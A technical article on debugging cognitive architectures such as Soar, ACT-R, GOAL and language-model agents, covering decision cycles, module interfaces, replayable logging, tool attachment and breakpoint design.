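# Inspecting and debugging the internal state of cognitive architectures

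## What a cognitive architecture contains and what debugging it requires

A cognitive architecture consists of the fixed modules, memories and control cycle that an artificial agent uses to store and apply its knowledge. A module is a part of the architecture with its own function, inputs, outputs and internal state, such as vision, long-term memory or motor control. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes an architecture as task-independent infrastructure, so the same software can run a mobile robot or a computer game character, and only the knowledge differs. Inspecting such a system means reading what its modules hold and exchange while the agent runs. Debugging it means using those readings and other evidence to find and correct the defect that causes wrong behaviour.

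A 2016 review counted 195 cognitive architectures, about 55 of them active (cited in Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, 2019, *ACT-R*). The two oldest and most widely used are Soar, which dates from the early 1980s and is used mainly to build AI agents, and ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), which psychologists use mainly to model human behaviour. Both run on production rules, if-then rules that act when their conditions match working memory, the contents currently available to the agent's decisions. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an early example by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, a thermostat with a rule that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. An architecture adds control to a collection of such rules by fixing when the agent takes in new data, how it chooses among available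 actions, and what it can recall.

### A decision cycle in Soar

Soar's working memory holds percepts, goals, the results of recent reasoning, and buffers for exchanging data with other modules. Soar also has three long-term memories. Procedural memory holds rules, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds records of the agent's past experience. On each cycle Soar chooses an operator, which is an action that can be internal, such as adding two numbers or starting a retrieval, or external, such as moving a robot forward. Rules supply the knowledge for proposing, evaluating and applying operators, and all matching rules fire in parallel.

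Laird illustrates this with an agent that has to build a tower of blocks at a given place. In the input phase, Soar puts new data from perception and earlier retrievals into the buffers. In the elaboration phase, a proposal rule matches every block that sits on another block and has nothing on top of it, and proposes moving that block to the table. If there are three such blocks, the rule fires three times and creates three candidate operators. For each candidate that would move a block already in the tower, an evaluation rule then creates a preference rejecting it. Preferences are stored in a separate preference memory, and they can also rank one operator above another or mark two as equal. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. In the application phase, a rule that matches the selected operator writes a motor command into a buffer, and in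 the output phase Soar sends the command to the motor module.

If the evaluation rule instead rejects one of the three candidates and nothing ranks the other two, Soar reaches an impasse. It creates a substate, a new region of working memory that records why the decision failed, and runs the same cycle inside it until the reasoning there produces a preference. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when the same operator stays selected from one cycle to the next. The type of impasse is useful in debugging because it points to the type of knowledge that was missing. Soar agents also use impasses to plan, and a physical action that takes several cycles to finish will cause one, so an impasse is not in itself an error.

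### A decision cycle in ACT-R

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R as a set of modules that run in parallel, including vision, control of the hands, the current goal and declarative memory, which holds facts. Each module has at least one buffer, and a buffer holds a single chunk, a small record with named slots. (In Soar, "chunk" means a learned rule.) The buffers are all of ACT-R's working memory. Its rules have access only to these buffers, so most of what happens inside the visual module or declarative memory never reaches them. In the theory, exactly one rule fires in each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds.

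The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) works through a model that counts from 2 to 4. Its declarative memory contains facts such as "after 2 comes 3". At time zero, the goal buffer receives a chunk with the start and end numbers, and a rule named START matches. The rule fires at 0.050 seconds and requests the fact that begins with 2, which declarative memory returns at 0.100. A rule named INCREMENT then matches because the number in the goal buffer equals the first number of the retrieved fact. When it fires at 0.150, the model prints 2, advances the goal to 3, and requests the next fact. Two firings later, the model prints 4 and stops.

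The tutorial prints the trace of this run, a time-stamped record of its events. The model selects the stopping rule at 0.250 seconds, while declarative memory is still fetching the fact that begins with 4. That fact arrives at 0.300 seconds, when the model no longer needs it. Because modules run on their own schedules, a reader who expects each event to follow from the one above it will misread the trace, even in a model this small.

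### The same roles in a language-model agent

A language-model agent combines one or more large language models, which do the reasoning, with memory, tools and control code. Sumers and colleagues' CoALA framework describes such agents in terms borrowed from Soar and related architectures. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for reasoning about agent memory. CoALA starts from an analogy between language models and production rules. A production rule can rewrite one string as another, and a language model given a prompt X returns a continuation Y drawn from the distribution P(Y | X), so one can treat the model as a very large set of probabilistic rules.

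The model retains nothing between calls. In CoALA, information persists in a working memory outside the model, a data structure that holds the agent's goals, recent observations and intermediate results. For each call, the control code selects some of these contents, fills in a prompt template and sends the text to the model. It then parses the reply into, say, the name of an action and its arguments, and writes these to working memory. A fact can therefore be in working memory but never reach the model because the template left it out.

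A household agent fails to clean a plate and stores the note "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". Sumers and colleagues take this example from Reflexion, a system in which a model writes down lessons from its failures. On the next attempt the agent retrieves the note, the model proposes washing the plate in the sink, and the control code carries out the command and stores the observation that comes back as text. More elaborate agents generate several proposals, score them and select one, much as Soar does.

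| Role | Soar | ACT-R | Language-model agent in CoALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Graph of symbols with no size limit | One chunk in each buffer | Variables in the control code; some go into the prompt |
| Skills | Rules, grouped around operators | Production rules | Model weights and program code |
| Facts | Semantic memory | Declarative memory | Semantic memory, usually text |
| Past experience | Episodic memory | No separate store | Stored histories of earlier cycles |
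| Choice of action | Preferences and a fixed procedure | Matching rule with the highest utility, plus noise | Proposals from the model, sometimes scored |
| Contact with the world | Perception, motor and spatial-visual modules | Visual, manual and other modules | Tools, robots, dialogue |

The correspondence is inexact in places. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that CoALA prescribes no formal counterpart to Soar's rule learning and has no explicit retrieval formulas like ACT-R's. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* objects that the framework separates facts from experiences only in name, without specifying how each should change or fade. If an agent acts on a fact that newer evidence has overturned, the framework therefore provides no way to tell whether the agent's memory malfunctioned or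 worked as designed.

### Four kinds of internal state

Symbolic contents are the easiest to read. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2021) shows that both architectures build working memory from triples of a node, a label and a value, such as "block 3, on, table". Rules and goals are symbolic too, and in a language-model agent most of this is plain text. A readable name can still mislead, because a symbol's meaning depends on how the agent derives and uses it. An element labelled "obstacle" represents an obstacle only if the perceptual data and the rules treat it as one.

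Numerical quantities govern which symbols the agent retrieves and which action it takes. In ACT-R every chunk in declarative memory has an activation, which here means how retrievable the memory is and has nothing to do with the activations of a neural network. Anderson and colleagues define the activation of chunk i as

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

where Bᵢ reflects how recently and how often the agent has used the chunk, Wⱼ is the attention on element j of the current goal, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of association between that element and the chunk. The first term is Bᵢ = ln(Σₖ tₖ^−d), with tₖ the time since the kth use and d usually 0.5, so each use counts for less as it recedes. The probability of a successful retrieval is

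P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Aᵢ − τ)/s))

where τ is a threshold and s, typically about 0.4, sets the amount of noise. With that much noise, a chunk one full unit above the threshold still fails to come back about 8% of the time. Rules compete in a similar way. If several match, the chance that rule i fires is e^(Uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ e^(Uⱼ/t), where Uᵢ is the rule's utility, a learned estimate of its worth, and t again sets the noise. A run can therefore go wrong although every symbol in it is correct.

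Laird classes these quantities as metadata and notes that in both architectures the agent's own rules can neither read nor directly change them. An ACT-R model cannot directly report that it nearly failed to recall something, so a tool has to get the relevant quantity from the underlying software. Some metadata are relational, such as Soar's record of which rule firing created a given element, and these help explain a decision after the fact.

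Only modules that contain a neural network have neural activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally for a given input. The network's weights, by contrast, stay the same across inputs unless someone retrains it. A single number inside a language model lacks the definition and equation that each of ACT-R's quantities has. Sumers and colleagues call this opaqueness the primary disadvantage of language models compared with production rules. To read a property out of activations, researchers need another tool, such as a probe, which is a small model they train for the purpose.

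The remaining kind is messages between modules: commands, retrieval cues, results, and status reports such as "busy" or "failure". Soar places a command to a module in a buffer, where it shows up in working memory, whereas ACT-R sends the command straight to the module, so a tool that displayed only the buffers would not show it. In a language-model agent, the messages are prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results. Ritter and colleagues mention that in ACT-R a rapid series of rule firings can overwrite motor commands before the hands act on them, and that too many commands at once can jam the motor system so that the model does nothing. The defect in these cases is in the timing of the messages, and each rule involved may be correct.

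### Failures, faults and the four subtasks of debugging

*Automating Failure Detection in Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2016) uses the standard engineering definitions of failure and fault. A failure is an event in which the system does not perform a required function within specified limits, and a fault is the incorrect step, process or data definition that causes it. The paper uses a list of failures that occur in agent programs, such as ignoring a percept, keeping a goal that the agent should have dropped, and choosing the wrong action. Each entry describes a symptom but does not identify where the fault is.

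In the counting model, a failure can appear far from the fault that causes it. Suppose the modeler mistypes one fact so that it gives 5 as the number after 3. The model prints 2, 3 and 5, and the stopping rule never matches because the model never reaches 4. The failure is the printed 5, but the rule that prints it is correct. The fault is one wrong number that was in declarative memory before the run began. Going by the timing in the tutorial's trace, the bad fact would enter the retrieval buffer at 0.200 seconds and the model would print the wrong number at 0.350 seconds.

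*Designing a source-level debugger for cognitive agent programs* (2017), by the same three researchers, adopts Katz and Anderson's division of debugging into four subtasks: understanding the program, testing it, locating the error and repairing it. Here, understanding means knowing that INCREMENT copies the next number from a retrieved fact and does no arithmetic. Testing reproduces the failure and shows that a count from 4 to 6 comes out right while any count that passes through 3 goes wrong. To locate the error, the programmer follows the trace back from the printed 5 to the fact that supplied it. The repair changes one number, and the programmer then tests the program again because a correction can introduce new defects. In practice the subtasks overlap. Interview studies that Koeman and colleagues cite describe programmers repeatedly refining a hypothesis as they gather information.

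### Why agents are harder to debug than ordinary programs

A programmer can usually tell the order of events in an ordinary program by reading the code. A set of production rules has no such order, because which rule acts next depends on the contents of working memory and on how the architecture evaluates the rules. Errors can therefore show up in parts of the rule set that seem unrelated to the fault. Koeman and colleagues give an example in GOAL, a programming language for agents, where rules may run in random order and an agent can reach the same goal through either of two actions. Reaching the goal looks identical whichever action the agent takes, but it comes from different places in the program.

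Some changes to an agent's state don't come from any line of its code. A GOAL agent receives messages at a fixed point in its cycle without any instruction to check for them, and a goal is removed from its memory once the agent has achieved it. Similarly, Soar withdraws a proposed operator when the rule that proposed it stops matching, though no rule deletes the proposal. A programmer who pauses execution only at lines of code will miss these changes, so debuggers for agents also need to pause at points in the cycle.

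Rerunning the program, the usual next step, often doesn't help either. The environment keeps changing, several agents run at once in no guaranteed order, and a single agent may make random choices. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker report in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (2017) that a second run of the same multi-agent system differs from the first more often than not, so the programmer may see a different bug or none at all. Their test agents, which played a fast-moving video game, received about 100 events per second. A language model adds more randomness whenever it samples its reply.

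Even with a faithful record of the run, a developer may have to search far back for the fault. According to Koeman and colleagues, agent programs most often fail by not selecting the right action, and the faults that cause this occur in states long before anyone detects the problem. Newell thought this was true of minds in general. In a passage that Anderson and colleagues quote, he wrote that behaviour has "causal tendrils that extend back through large parts of the total cognitive system".

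Learning lengthens the chain further, because the program that fails may no longer be the one its author wrote. ACT-R can combine two rules that fire in succession into a single rule. Anderson and colleagues describe a model that looks up the number paired with the word "vanilla" and types 7. After enough practice, it has a rule for typing 7 when it sees "vanilla", without the lookup. If the stored pair was wrong, correcting it in declarative memory would leave the learned rule in place, and the model could keep typing 7. Sumers and colleagues warn of a similar danger in language-model agents that rewrite their own code. They consider rewriting code much riskier than storing new facts or experiences.

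The evidence from Koeman and colleagues concerns rule-based agents and applies only partly to language-model agents. A language-model agent's control code runs in the order it is written, so a programmer can step through it line by line. But the agent usually chooses its action inside a call to the model, where the programmer has no lines to step through.

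## Defining interfaces so that tools can attach to each module

A tool can record the inputs and outputs of a language model call, a vision system or a memory store. What a developer can learn from these recordings depends on the module's functional interface, which declares the form, meaning and timing of what passes into and out of the module. If the declaration is complete, the developer can take the module out of the agent and study it alone. But if the module also receives input by an undeclared route, the recordings will look complete but lead the developer to wrong conclusions.

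### Rerunning one module by itself

One can write a module as a function that turns an input and a current state into an output and a next state:

(yₜ, sₜ₊₁) = f(xₜ, sₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, sₜ is the state before the step, yₜ is the output and sₜ₊₁ is the state afterwards. ACT-R's declarative memory fits this form. Its input is a retrieval request, its state is the set of stored chunks with their history of use, and its output is a chunk or a report of failure. Many modules also make random choices, so the function needs a third argument for the random draws:

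(yₜ, sₜ₊₁) = f(xₜ, sₜ, rₜ)

Suppose a tool logs the starting state s₀ and then the input and the random draws at every step. To rerun the module, it starts from s₀ and supplies x₀ and r₀. Since f receives the same arguments as in the original run, it returns the same y₀ and s₁, and by the same reasoning every later step also matches. The tool needs only one saved state, however long the run, and it can rerun the module without the environment or any other module. Logging the outputs is optional, but it lets the developer confirm that the rerun matches.

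All this holds only if f depends on nothing except its three arguments. If f directly read a clock, a global variable, a file on disk or another module's memory, that would be a hidden channel. Such channels are easy to overlook. In ACT-R, for example, a chunk's activation (how retrievable it is) includes a contribution from the current goal, which the retrieval request need not mention. Suppose a chunk's base-level activation is 0.5 below the retrieval threshold, the goal adds 1.0, and the noise parameter is 0.4. The retrieval then succeeds about 78% of the time, compared with about 22% without the goal's contribution. A tool that logged only the requests would get some retrievals wrong on the rerun, even if it had every random draw. The log must also include the goal's contents and, because activation decays, the time of each request. Treating both as part of x removes the hidden channel.

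The equation also applies to a group of connected modules, provided that the group's state includes any messages in transit between them. A developer who suspects that two modules are mishandling each other's messages can isolate the pair and rerun it on the inputs that came from outside it.

Recorded inputs reliably test a repaired module only up to the first output that differs from the original. After that, the rest of the agent would have behaved differently and sent the module other inputs. Rerunning the module alone can show that the repair fixes a particular step, but not that the whole agent would have succeeded.

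A language model's input is the complete prompt and settings such as the sampling temperature. A developer who calls a model on another company's servers usually cannot log the random draws, and the company may change the model between runs. The developer can still rerun the agent's other modules, but not the model, by logging the model's reply and feeding it to them.

### BriCA's three phases

BriCA (Brain-inspired Computing Architecture) is a software platform for connecting many machine-learning modules into one agent. Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues, in *Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing*, presented its version 0 in 2015, and it builds the module equation directly into the code. Every module has input ports, output ports, an internal state and an update interval. The programmer supplies a method named fire, which has the form "out, states ←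 fire(in, states)" and depends only on the input ports and the current state. A scheduler calls the module at its interval, and each call has three phases:

1. Input: the platform copies the values of the connected output ports into the module's input ports.
2. Fire: the module computes its results and its new state, and places the results in a temporary buffer.
3. Output: the platform copies the buffer to the module's output ports, where other modules can read it.

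The temporary buffer prevents bugs that depend on the order in which modules run. Suppose module A adds 1 to B's last output, and module B doubles A's last output. A's output port holds 1, B's holds 2, and both modules are due to fire. If each wrote its result straight to its port, running A first would set A's output to 3 and B's to 6, while running B first would set B's output to 2 and A's to 3. If the scheduler instead completes each phase for both modules before starting the next, A reads 2 and B reads 1, so their outputs are 3 and 2 regardless of which module it handles first.

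A tool can also take measurements between phases. After the input phase, it can log the module's input and state. Between firing and output, it can read the result before any other module receives it, or substitute a different value to see what changes downstream. Because a port keeps its value until the module next fires, a tool that logs only the changes can reconstruct what any port held at any time.

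Modules in BriCA exchange messages and do not share memory. Takahashi and colleagues chose this design so that the platform could grow to large numbers of modules, but it also removes the most obvious hidden channel between them. Others remain possible because version 0 uses Java, which lets a fire method read a global variable, so programmers have to avoid doing so themselves.

The speed at which modules must exchange messages limits where a tool can attach. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so Takahashi and colleagues took one millisecond as the relevant time scale and allowed 1% of it, 10 microseconds, for passing a message. Version 0 took about 0.1 microseconds within a single process. Robotics systems that pass messages between processes typically take tens to hundreds of microseconds. A tool that had to forward every message across a network before it reached the receiving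 module would therefore probably exceed the limit, but a tool that received a copy would not delay the message.

The data passing through the ports is less informative than the phases might suggest. In version 0, every port carries a list of 16-bit integers, which a tool can read correctly without showing what the numbers represent. Takahashi and colleagues called this format provisional. When they moved an older architecture, CITTA, onto BriCA, they found that it used tree structures internally, and they did not get as far as encoding these as lists of numbers.

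### Deriving modules and interfaces from brain anatomy

The equation doesn't specify where one module should end and the next begin. Most developers divide an agent in whatever way seems convenient. The Whole Brain Architecture project bases these divisions on brain anatomy. The project is a Japanese effort to build general AI modelled on the brain, and is the main intended user of BriCA. Yamakawa (2021) calls the method structure-constrained interface decomposition in *The whole brain architecture approach*.

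This approach relies on two diagrams. One maps brain circuits and the nerve connections between them. The other is a software component diagram that specifies each component's function and each signal's meaning. The smallest circuit on the map is a uniform circuit, a population of mostly the same type of neuron within one region. Because such a population sends one kind of signal, its output can serve as a single argument in a software interface.

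The designer first chooses a brain region and a top-level function for it. While doing so, the designer maps the anatomy around the region and checks that at least one component diagram could produce the region's outputs from its inputs. The designer then breaks the function down in as many ways as possible, each time matching components to circuits and signals to connections. Finally, the designer rejects the candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. Anatomy rules out many candidates because they need a signal from one component to another where no nerve fibres run between the corresponding circuits.

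Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. A well-known theory holds that they carry out a form of reinforcement learning in which one part chooses actions and another predicts reward. In the resulting diagram, a part of the striatum becomes a component that calculates the value of each action. The dopamine signal from a region called the substantia nigra pars compacta becomes the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things went than predicted. A developer who attaches a tool to that connection should see the error shrink towards zero on a well-practised task with predictable rewards. If it doesn't, the fault probably lies in the component that predicts reward or in the signals that reach it.

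Yamakawa stresses that the diagram is hypothetical, and more than one diagram can fit the same anatomy. This is a serious limitation for learning about the brain, but it matters less for debugging. The developer builds the software to match the diagram, so the label "prediction error" specifies what the code must compute.

Yamakawa also recommends building the system in an order that makes faults easier to find. Learning components often behave differently from what the designer expected, and the difficulty grows rapidly when several interact. Developers therefore first build the complete system from simple rule-based stand-ins, known as stubs, and then gradually replace them with learning components. If the system worked before a replacement and fails after it, the developer knows which change triggered the failure. The fault may still lie elsewhere, for example in a neighbouring module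 that handled the stub's clean outputs but fails on noisier ones.

### Four ways to attach a tool

In ACT-R, the buffers are an obvious place to look, but requests to modules bypass them, so a tool also needs access to the running software. ACT-R 7 provides this through a remote interface based on JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a named function in another program and getting the result back as structured text. This allows a display or simulated task to be written in a language other than Lisp, which ACT-R itself uses. ACT-R's software page lists documentation for the interface alongside version 7.31, from August 2025. According to the readme in Ecosyste.ms' *Mirror of the official ACT-R Lisp implementation*, models typically run much faster in a "Lisp only" mode, which allows no external connections.

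Debuggers and environments connect to Soar through the same interface, as clients that exchange XML messages with the kernel, the program that runs the decision cycle. Soar's *SML Quick Start Guide* (SML stands for Soar Markup Language) gives an example in which a client adds a plane with a speed of 200 to the agent's input, runs the agent for two decisions, changes the speed to 300 and reads the commands the agent returns. A debugger uses the same connection to print rules or working memory. It can also subscribe to events, such as a rule firing or the end of a phase, and the kernel then calls the debugger's code each time one occurs.

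Several clients can connect to one kernel at once, and they can connect or disconnect while the agent runs. In an example from Soar's introduction to its debugger, the user starts a Tower of Hanoi simulation that contains its own kernel, then connects the debugger to it. The trace starts mid-run. The user can stop the agent, look for the problem, make a change and disconnect. This is valuable in a large simulation, where restarting everything to attach a tool might make the failure disappear.

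Tools that share an agent can interfere with each other. Soar's technical FAQ warns that one client may delete an agent that another is using, so each should subscribe to shutdown events. Soar normally holds new input until the next input phase, but a client that changes the input in response to a rule firing may do so in the middle of a phase, with unpredictable results. The FAQ therefore recommends using events such as rule firings only to monitor the agent.

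VISTA, the Visualization Toolkit for Agents, is a message channel that isn't tied to any one architecture. The model sends messages about changes in its internal state to a separate display program. In 2004 Tor, Haynes and colleagues used VISTA for CaDaDis, a set of timeline displays that worked with Soar, ACT-R and the rule engine Jess, which they described in *Categorical Data Displays Generated from Three Architectures Illustrate Their Behavior*. They estimated that an expert programmer needs about an afternoon to connect an architecture they already know. For ACT-R this meant opening a network connection and modifying an existing function to send a message whenever a rule fired. Connecting Jess took three hours, including the time to write a reusable interface. Once an architecture is connected, a graduate student can typically add a new model in about an hour. These figures cover simple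 messages, such as the names of rules and operators, and come from the people who built the tool. An architecture that doesn't already have one central function for firing rules would presumably take longer to connect.

For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting software traces that includes conventions for generative AI. In the versions published in 2025, each model call, tool call or agent invocation becomes a span, a record with a start time, an end time and a link to the span that contains it. Standard attributes hold the model name, operation type and token count. A developer can therefore switch trace viewers without rewriting the agent. However, recording the text of prompts and replies is optional, partly because it may contain private data, so a trace can follow the conventions and still lack the information needed to rerun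 the agent. It will also lack any fact in working memory that never enters a prompt, unless the developer adds it.

| | What a tool receives | How it attaches | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R buffers and remote interface | Chunks, and results of functions it calls | Over a network connection to the running software | Requests sent directly to modules, if it reads only buffers |
| Soar Markup Language | Events, working memory, output of any Soar command | As one of several clients, before or during a run | Events from before it connected |
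| VISTA | Whatever messages the architecture's adapter sends | Through an adapter that a programmer writes once per architecture | Anything the adapter leaves out |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Timed records of model calls and tool calls | Through tracing code in the agent | Prompt text, if the developer leaves it off, and unused working memory |

Soar's arrangement seems the best of the four for finding faults, because a developer can run a new query on an agent that is already misbehaving. The others mostly require someone to decide beforehand what to send. The drawback of Soar's arrangement is that the tools work only with Soar.

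### COGENT, an agent with replaceable modules

In most language-model agents, one long prompt covers everything from reading the screen to choosing the action. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that divides this work among modules with declared inputs. The agent simulates a person using a desktop computer, and it can ask for help or give up. Its five modules are Observation, Cognition, Control, Action Reasoning and Execution. They share a memory, a model of the current situation, and a list of user attributes such as carefulness and frustration.

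Each process within these modules receives only what its interface lists. Observation takes a screenshot. A perception process within Cognition marks the regions that the simulated user notices and masks the rest of the image. Later reasoning works from the masked image, so it can propose clicking only on something the simulated user has noticed. Execution receives the full screenshot, but only to find the position of the control that Action Reasoning has chosen. Ordinary program code then checks that Execution has not changed the action or the text to enter. The modules pass typed records to each other, and each proposed action includes the evidence for it, its source and its expected outcome.

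Defined interfaces let a researcher replace one process and leave the rest alone. In one demonstration, Chi and colleagues replaced the motor process. The original jumped to a button in 0.008 seconds, while the replacement moved the cursor through 35 intermediate positions in 0.56 seconds, roughly as a hand would. Both clicked the intended button. In another demonstration, they altered the screenshot to imitate a form of red-green colour blindness. The agent could no longer tell a green "ready" item from a red "unavailable" one, so it first clicked a button that revealed text labels. Each demonstration is a single pair of runs that Chi and colleagues selected during development, so it shows how to trace a change through the modules but not how often the change would have that effect.

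They also tested five edits to the modules on 100 tasks, running each condition five times. They scored the agent on how often it predicted the exact next action of a recorded human user. The unedited agent did so 57.3% of the time. This fell to 53.6% when the researchers withheld the record of the previous action from the process that interprets the screen. Almost half of the lost matches (106 of 223) involved the decision to stop, which makes sense because the agent could no longer check whether its last action had worked.

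Another edit ruled out exploratory actions and allowed only those based on visible controls. Accuracy fell to 53.1%, and the share of invalid predictions rose by 7 percentage points. Among the decisions where neither version had an adapter error, a type of invalid prediction, the difference in accuracy was close to zero. The edit seems to have made the agent worse at producing usable output and may have had little effect on the quality of its choices, so the drop may not show that exploration matters. This check is worth running before drawing conclusions from a drop in performance after a module is replaced.

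Dividing the agent into modules did not make its predictions worse. In the main comparison, COGENT matched 59.8% of human actions exactly, compared with 53.7% for an ordinary computer-use agent told to imitate a user. However, COGENT makes more model calls. When Chi and colleagues gave the ordinary agent a similar number of calls on a second benchmark, its sequences of actions were about as close to human ones as COGENT's, but its overall mix of action types was still less human than COGENT's.

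### Choosing what crosses the interface

A narrow interface exposes a few simple items. Tor and colleagues gave CaDaDis a single public data type with an identifier, a label, start and end times and an optional list of dependencies. They argued that exposing more of the display program's own objects would tie it too closely to the architecture and make both harder to maintain. The narrow interface also made it possible to connect a new architecture in hours rather than weeks. But a narrow interface can leave out information a developer needs. At first, CaDaDis received only the names of Soar's operators. The Tower of Hanoi model applies a single operator repeatedly, so the display showed nothing useful until CaDaDis also received the operator's attributes.

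A wide interface helps users answer questions that nobody foresaw. Soar's, for example, accepts any command that a user could type at the Soar prompt. But tools that use a wide interface may come to depend on internal details and break when someone changes them.

Much of this conflict disappears if the interface for tools differs from the interface between modules. SIMCog-JS, a system that connects models in a Java version of ACT-R to tasks in a web browser, separates the two. Halverson, Reynolds and Blaha explain in *SIMCog-JS* that a modeler can mark a background panel as irrelevant to the task, so that it appears in the modeler's display but never in the model's visual field. Modules that exchange little are easy to rerun, and a tool can read a lot without making them harder to rerun, as long as it only reads.

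Updates can be events, which each report one change, or snapshots, which copy the current values at intervals. SIMCog-JS offers both. Halverson and colleagues recommend events for an indicator light that changes colour a few times a second, and regular polling for circles that move constantly, because sending an event for every movement would flood the connection. Polling misses anything that changes and changes back between two readings. Events record such changes, but if one is lost, every later value that depends on it may be wrong. A tool that connects late also lacks the starting values to which it would apply the events. In Soar, even a tool that connects promptly can miss something, because the kernel creates the agent's first state before tools usually subscribe to the trace. Tools that join mid-run therefore work best with one full snapshot followed by events. How much either method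 slows the agent, and how much storage it needs, depends on what is recorded.

Free text is the quickest format to add and the easiest to read. Soar can send its trace as plain text or as XML. The XML takes more work to display, but a program can extract values from it more safely. A tool that searches plain text for "speed: 200" stops working when someone changes the wording, often without an error message.

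The main drawback of typed data is the need for conversion. When developers connect Soar to ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, they have to write the translation between working-memory elements and robot messages by hand for each message type, according to THA Embedded Systems Lab's *Software Architecture*. Any of these translations can contain a mistake that the type system will accept. In SIMCog-JS, declaring an oval as a rectangle causes no format error, but the model sees a rectangle. For language-model agents, it is probably best to use typed fields for the step, sender and action but keep the full prompt and reply as text, since any summary of a prompt may omit the phrase that caused the failure.

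### Hidden channels and shifted meanings

Modules most often bypass an interface through shared memory. Suppose the planner and the executor in a language-model agent share a dictionary of variables. The planner sends the message "open the file", and the executor looks up the file name in the dictionary, where a third module has just replaced it. The messages are all correct, but a log of them doesn't show why the agent opened the wrong file, because the executor's interface doesn't declare that it reads the dictionary. COGENT's modules also share memory, but each process has a declared set of items that it receives, so a tool can log them as part of the input.

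Rerunning a module in isolation can test whether it depends on values outside its interface. If the logged input, state and random draws are the same but the output differs, something else must have influenced it. A matching output is weaker evidence that nothing else did, because a hidden value may have been the same both times. Changing suspected outside values between reruns makes the test stronger. The more densely modules connect, the more inputs a tool has to log before it can rerun any of them.

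A language model's training can also give a simulated user knowledge that isn't in its memory. Chi and colleagues gave one simulated user an empty memory to represent somebody who had never seen a set of icons. But they point out that the underlying model, which has seen many icons in training, may recognize one anyway. This doesn't affect reruns, because the model's weights stay the same from run to run, but it means that a researcher can't infer from an empty memory that the simulated user doesn't know what an icon means.

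A correctly formatted message can also stop meaning what the receiver assumes. If one developer changes a confidence score from a fraction to a percentage, a check that the field contains a number will accept both 0.9 and 90, but a module that acts whenever confidence exceeds 0.8 will now act almost every time. Learning can cause the same problem without anyone editing the code. Takahashi and colleagues discuss how training one module changes the relation between its inputs and outputs, which disrupts the modules that depend on it. The list of numbers it outputs keeps its length and type, but a value that used to indicate an obstacle on the left now indicates something else.

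Sometimes the action a model describes and the click the interface registers differ within a single step. In the empty-memory run of COGENT, the agent's fourth proposed action correctly named the smiling-face icon, but the click landed on the browser icon next to it. Chi and colleagues labelled their figures by the registered clicks rather than the model's descriptions. Display software can also introduce errors. If a model supplies no dependencies between events, CaDaDis can draw a line from each event to the one before it, and a viewer may mistake these default lines for causal links.

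Checks on form catch none of this, so an interface also needs checks on meaning. Declaring units and permitted ranges would catch the percentage. For a module that learns, a developer can keep a set of inputs with known correct outputs and rerun them after each round of training. Takahashi and colleagues suggest following the brain's development, in which the lower visual areas settle first, and they want the platform to let users try different training schedules. Fixing the early modules before training the later ones would keep the meaning of their signals stable. However, any error in an early module would also remain, and the later modules may learn to compensate for it. If they do, correcting the error would make the agent worse until they are retrained.

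## Recording a run, stepping through it and replaying it

A debugger with access to an agent's modules can pause the run and show what they contain, or record the run for a developer to examine later. Pausing is simpler, but the agent's environment and the other agents in it often keep running, and pausing works best when they stop too.

### Breakpoints in the code and in the decision cycle

A breakpoint is a point where a debugger can suspend the program. A code-based breakpoint has a location in the source, such as the condition of a rule. A cycle-based breakpoint marks an event in the decision cycle, such as the removal of an achieved goal, and may not correspond to any line of code.

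Before designing a debugger for the agent language GOAL, Koeman and colleagues reviewed seven agent platforms, including an earlier version of GOAL. In six of them, the debugging tools never showed an agent's source code while the agent was running. The seventh relied on the ordinary Java debugger, which could lead the programmer into the platform's own code. Most of these tools could suspend an agent at points in its cycle, so a programmer could see that a goal had disappeared but had to work out which rule had removed it.

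GOAL's new debugger offers both kinds of breakpoint. Where the two would show the same state, it uses the code-based one, because the programmer then also sees the relevant code. For example, GOAL processes new percepts in a particular group of rules, so the debugger can show the percepts when the agent enters that group and doesn't need a separate breakpoint for their arrival.

### Deriving a stepping diagram for GOAL

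When a programmer presses "step", the debugger has to decide where to stop next, and a set of rules has no fixed order to follow. Koeman and colleagues therefore derive a stepping diagram, which specifies the next stop from every breakpoint, in four steps:

1. Draw the language's syntax tree. A GOAL program contains groups of rules, which GOAL calls modules although they are not parts of the architecture. Each rule has a condition and one or more actions, and an action that the programmer defines has a precondition and a postcondition.
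2. Keep as code-based breakpoints only the places where the agent inspects or changes its beliefs and goals, or enters a group of rules.
3. Search the decision cycle for important events that the tree lacks. GOAL has only one, the achievement of a goal, and the programmer can switch on a breakpoint for it.
4. Define the commands "into", "over" and "out" as movements on the tree. "Into" goes down to the next breakpoint, and "over" goes to the next one on the same level.

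"Out" needs the most care. It climbs until it finds a part of the program with work left to do, then descends to the first breakpoint there. Suppose the agent has just applied the postcondition of the last action in a rule. If the rule group has more rules, "out" stops at the condition of the next one. Otherwise, it returns to the place that called the group. If it climbed only to the nearest breakpoint above, it would return to the start of the group, which the agent entered some time ago.

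Some steps still land in unexpected places, because an action's precondition may be in a different file from the rule that chose the action. The debugger adds a short explanation at these points, such as the name of the selected action. It also shows the values of the variables in the code that is about to run, so a programmer can see when a condition has no solutions and know that the rule's action won't run next.

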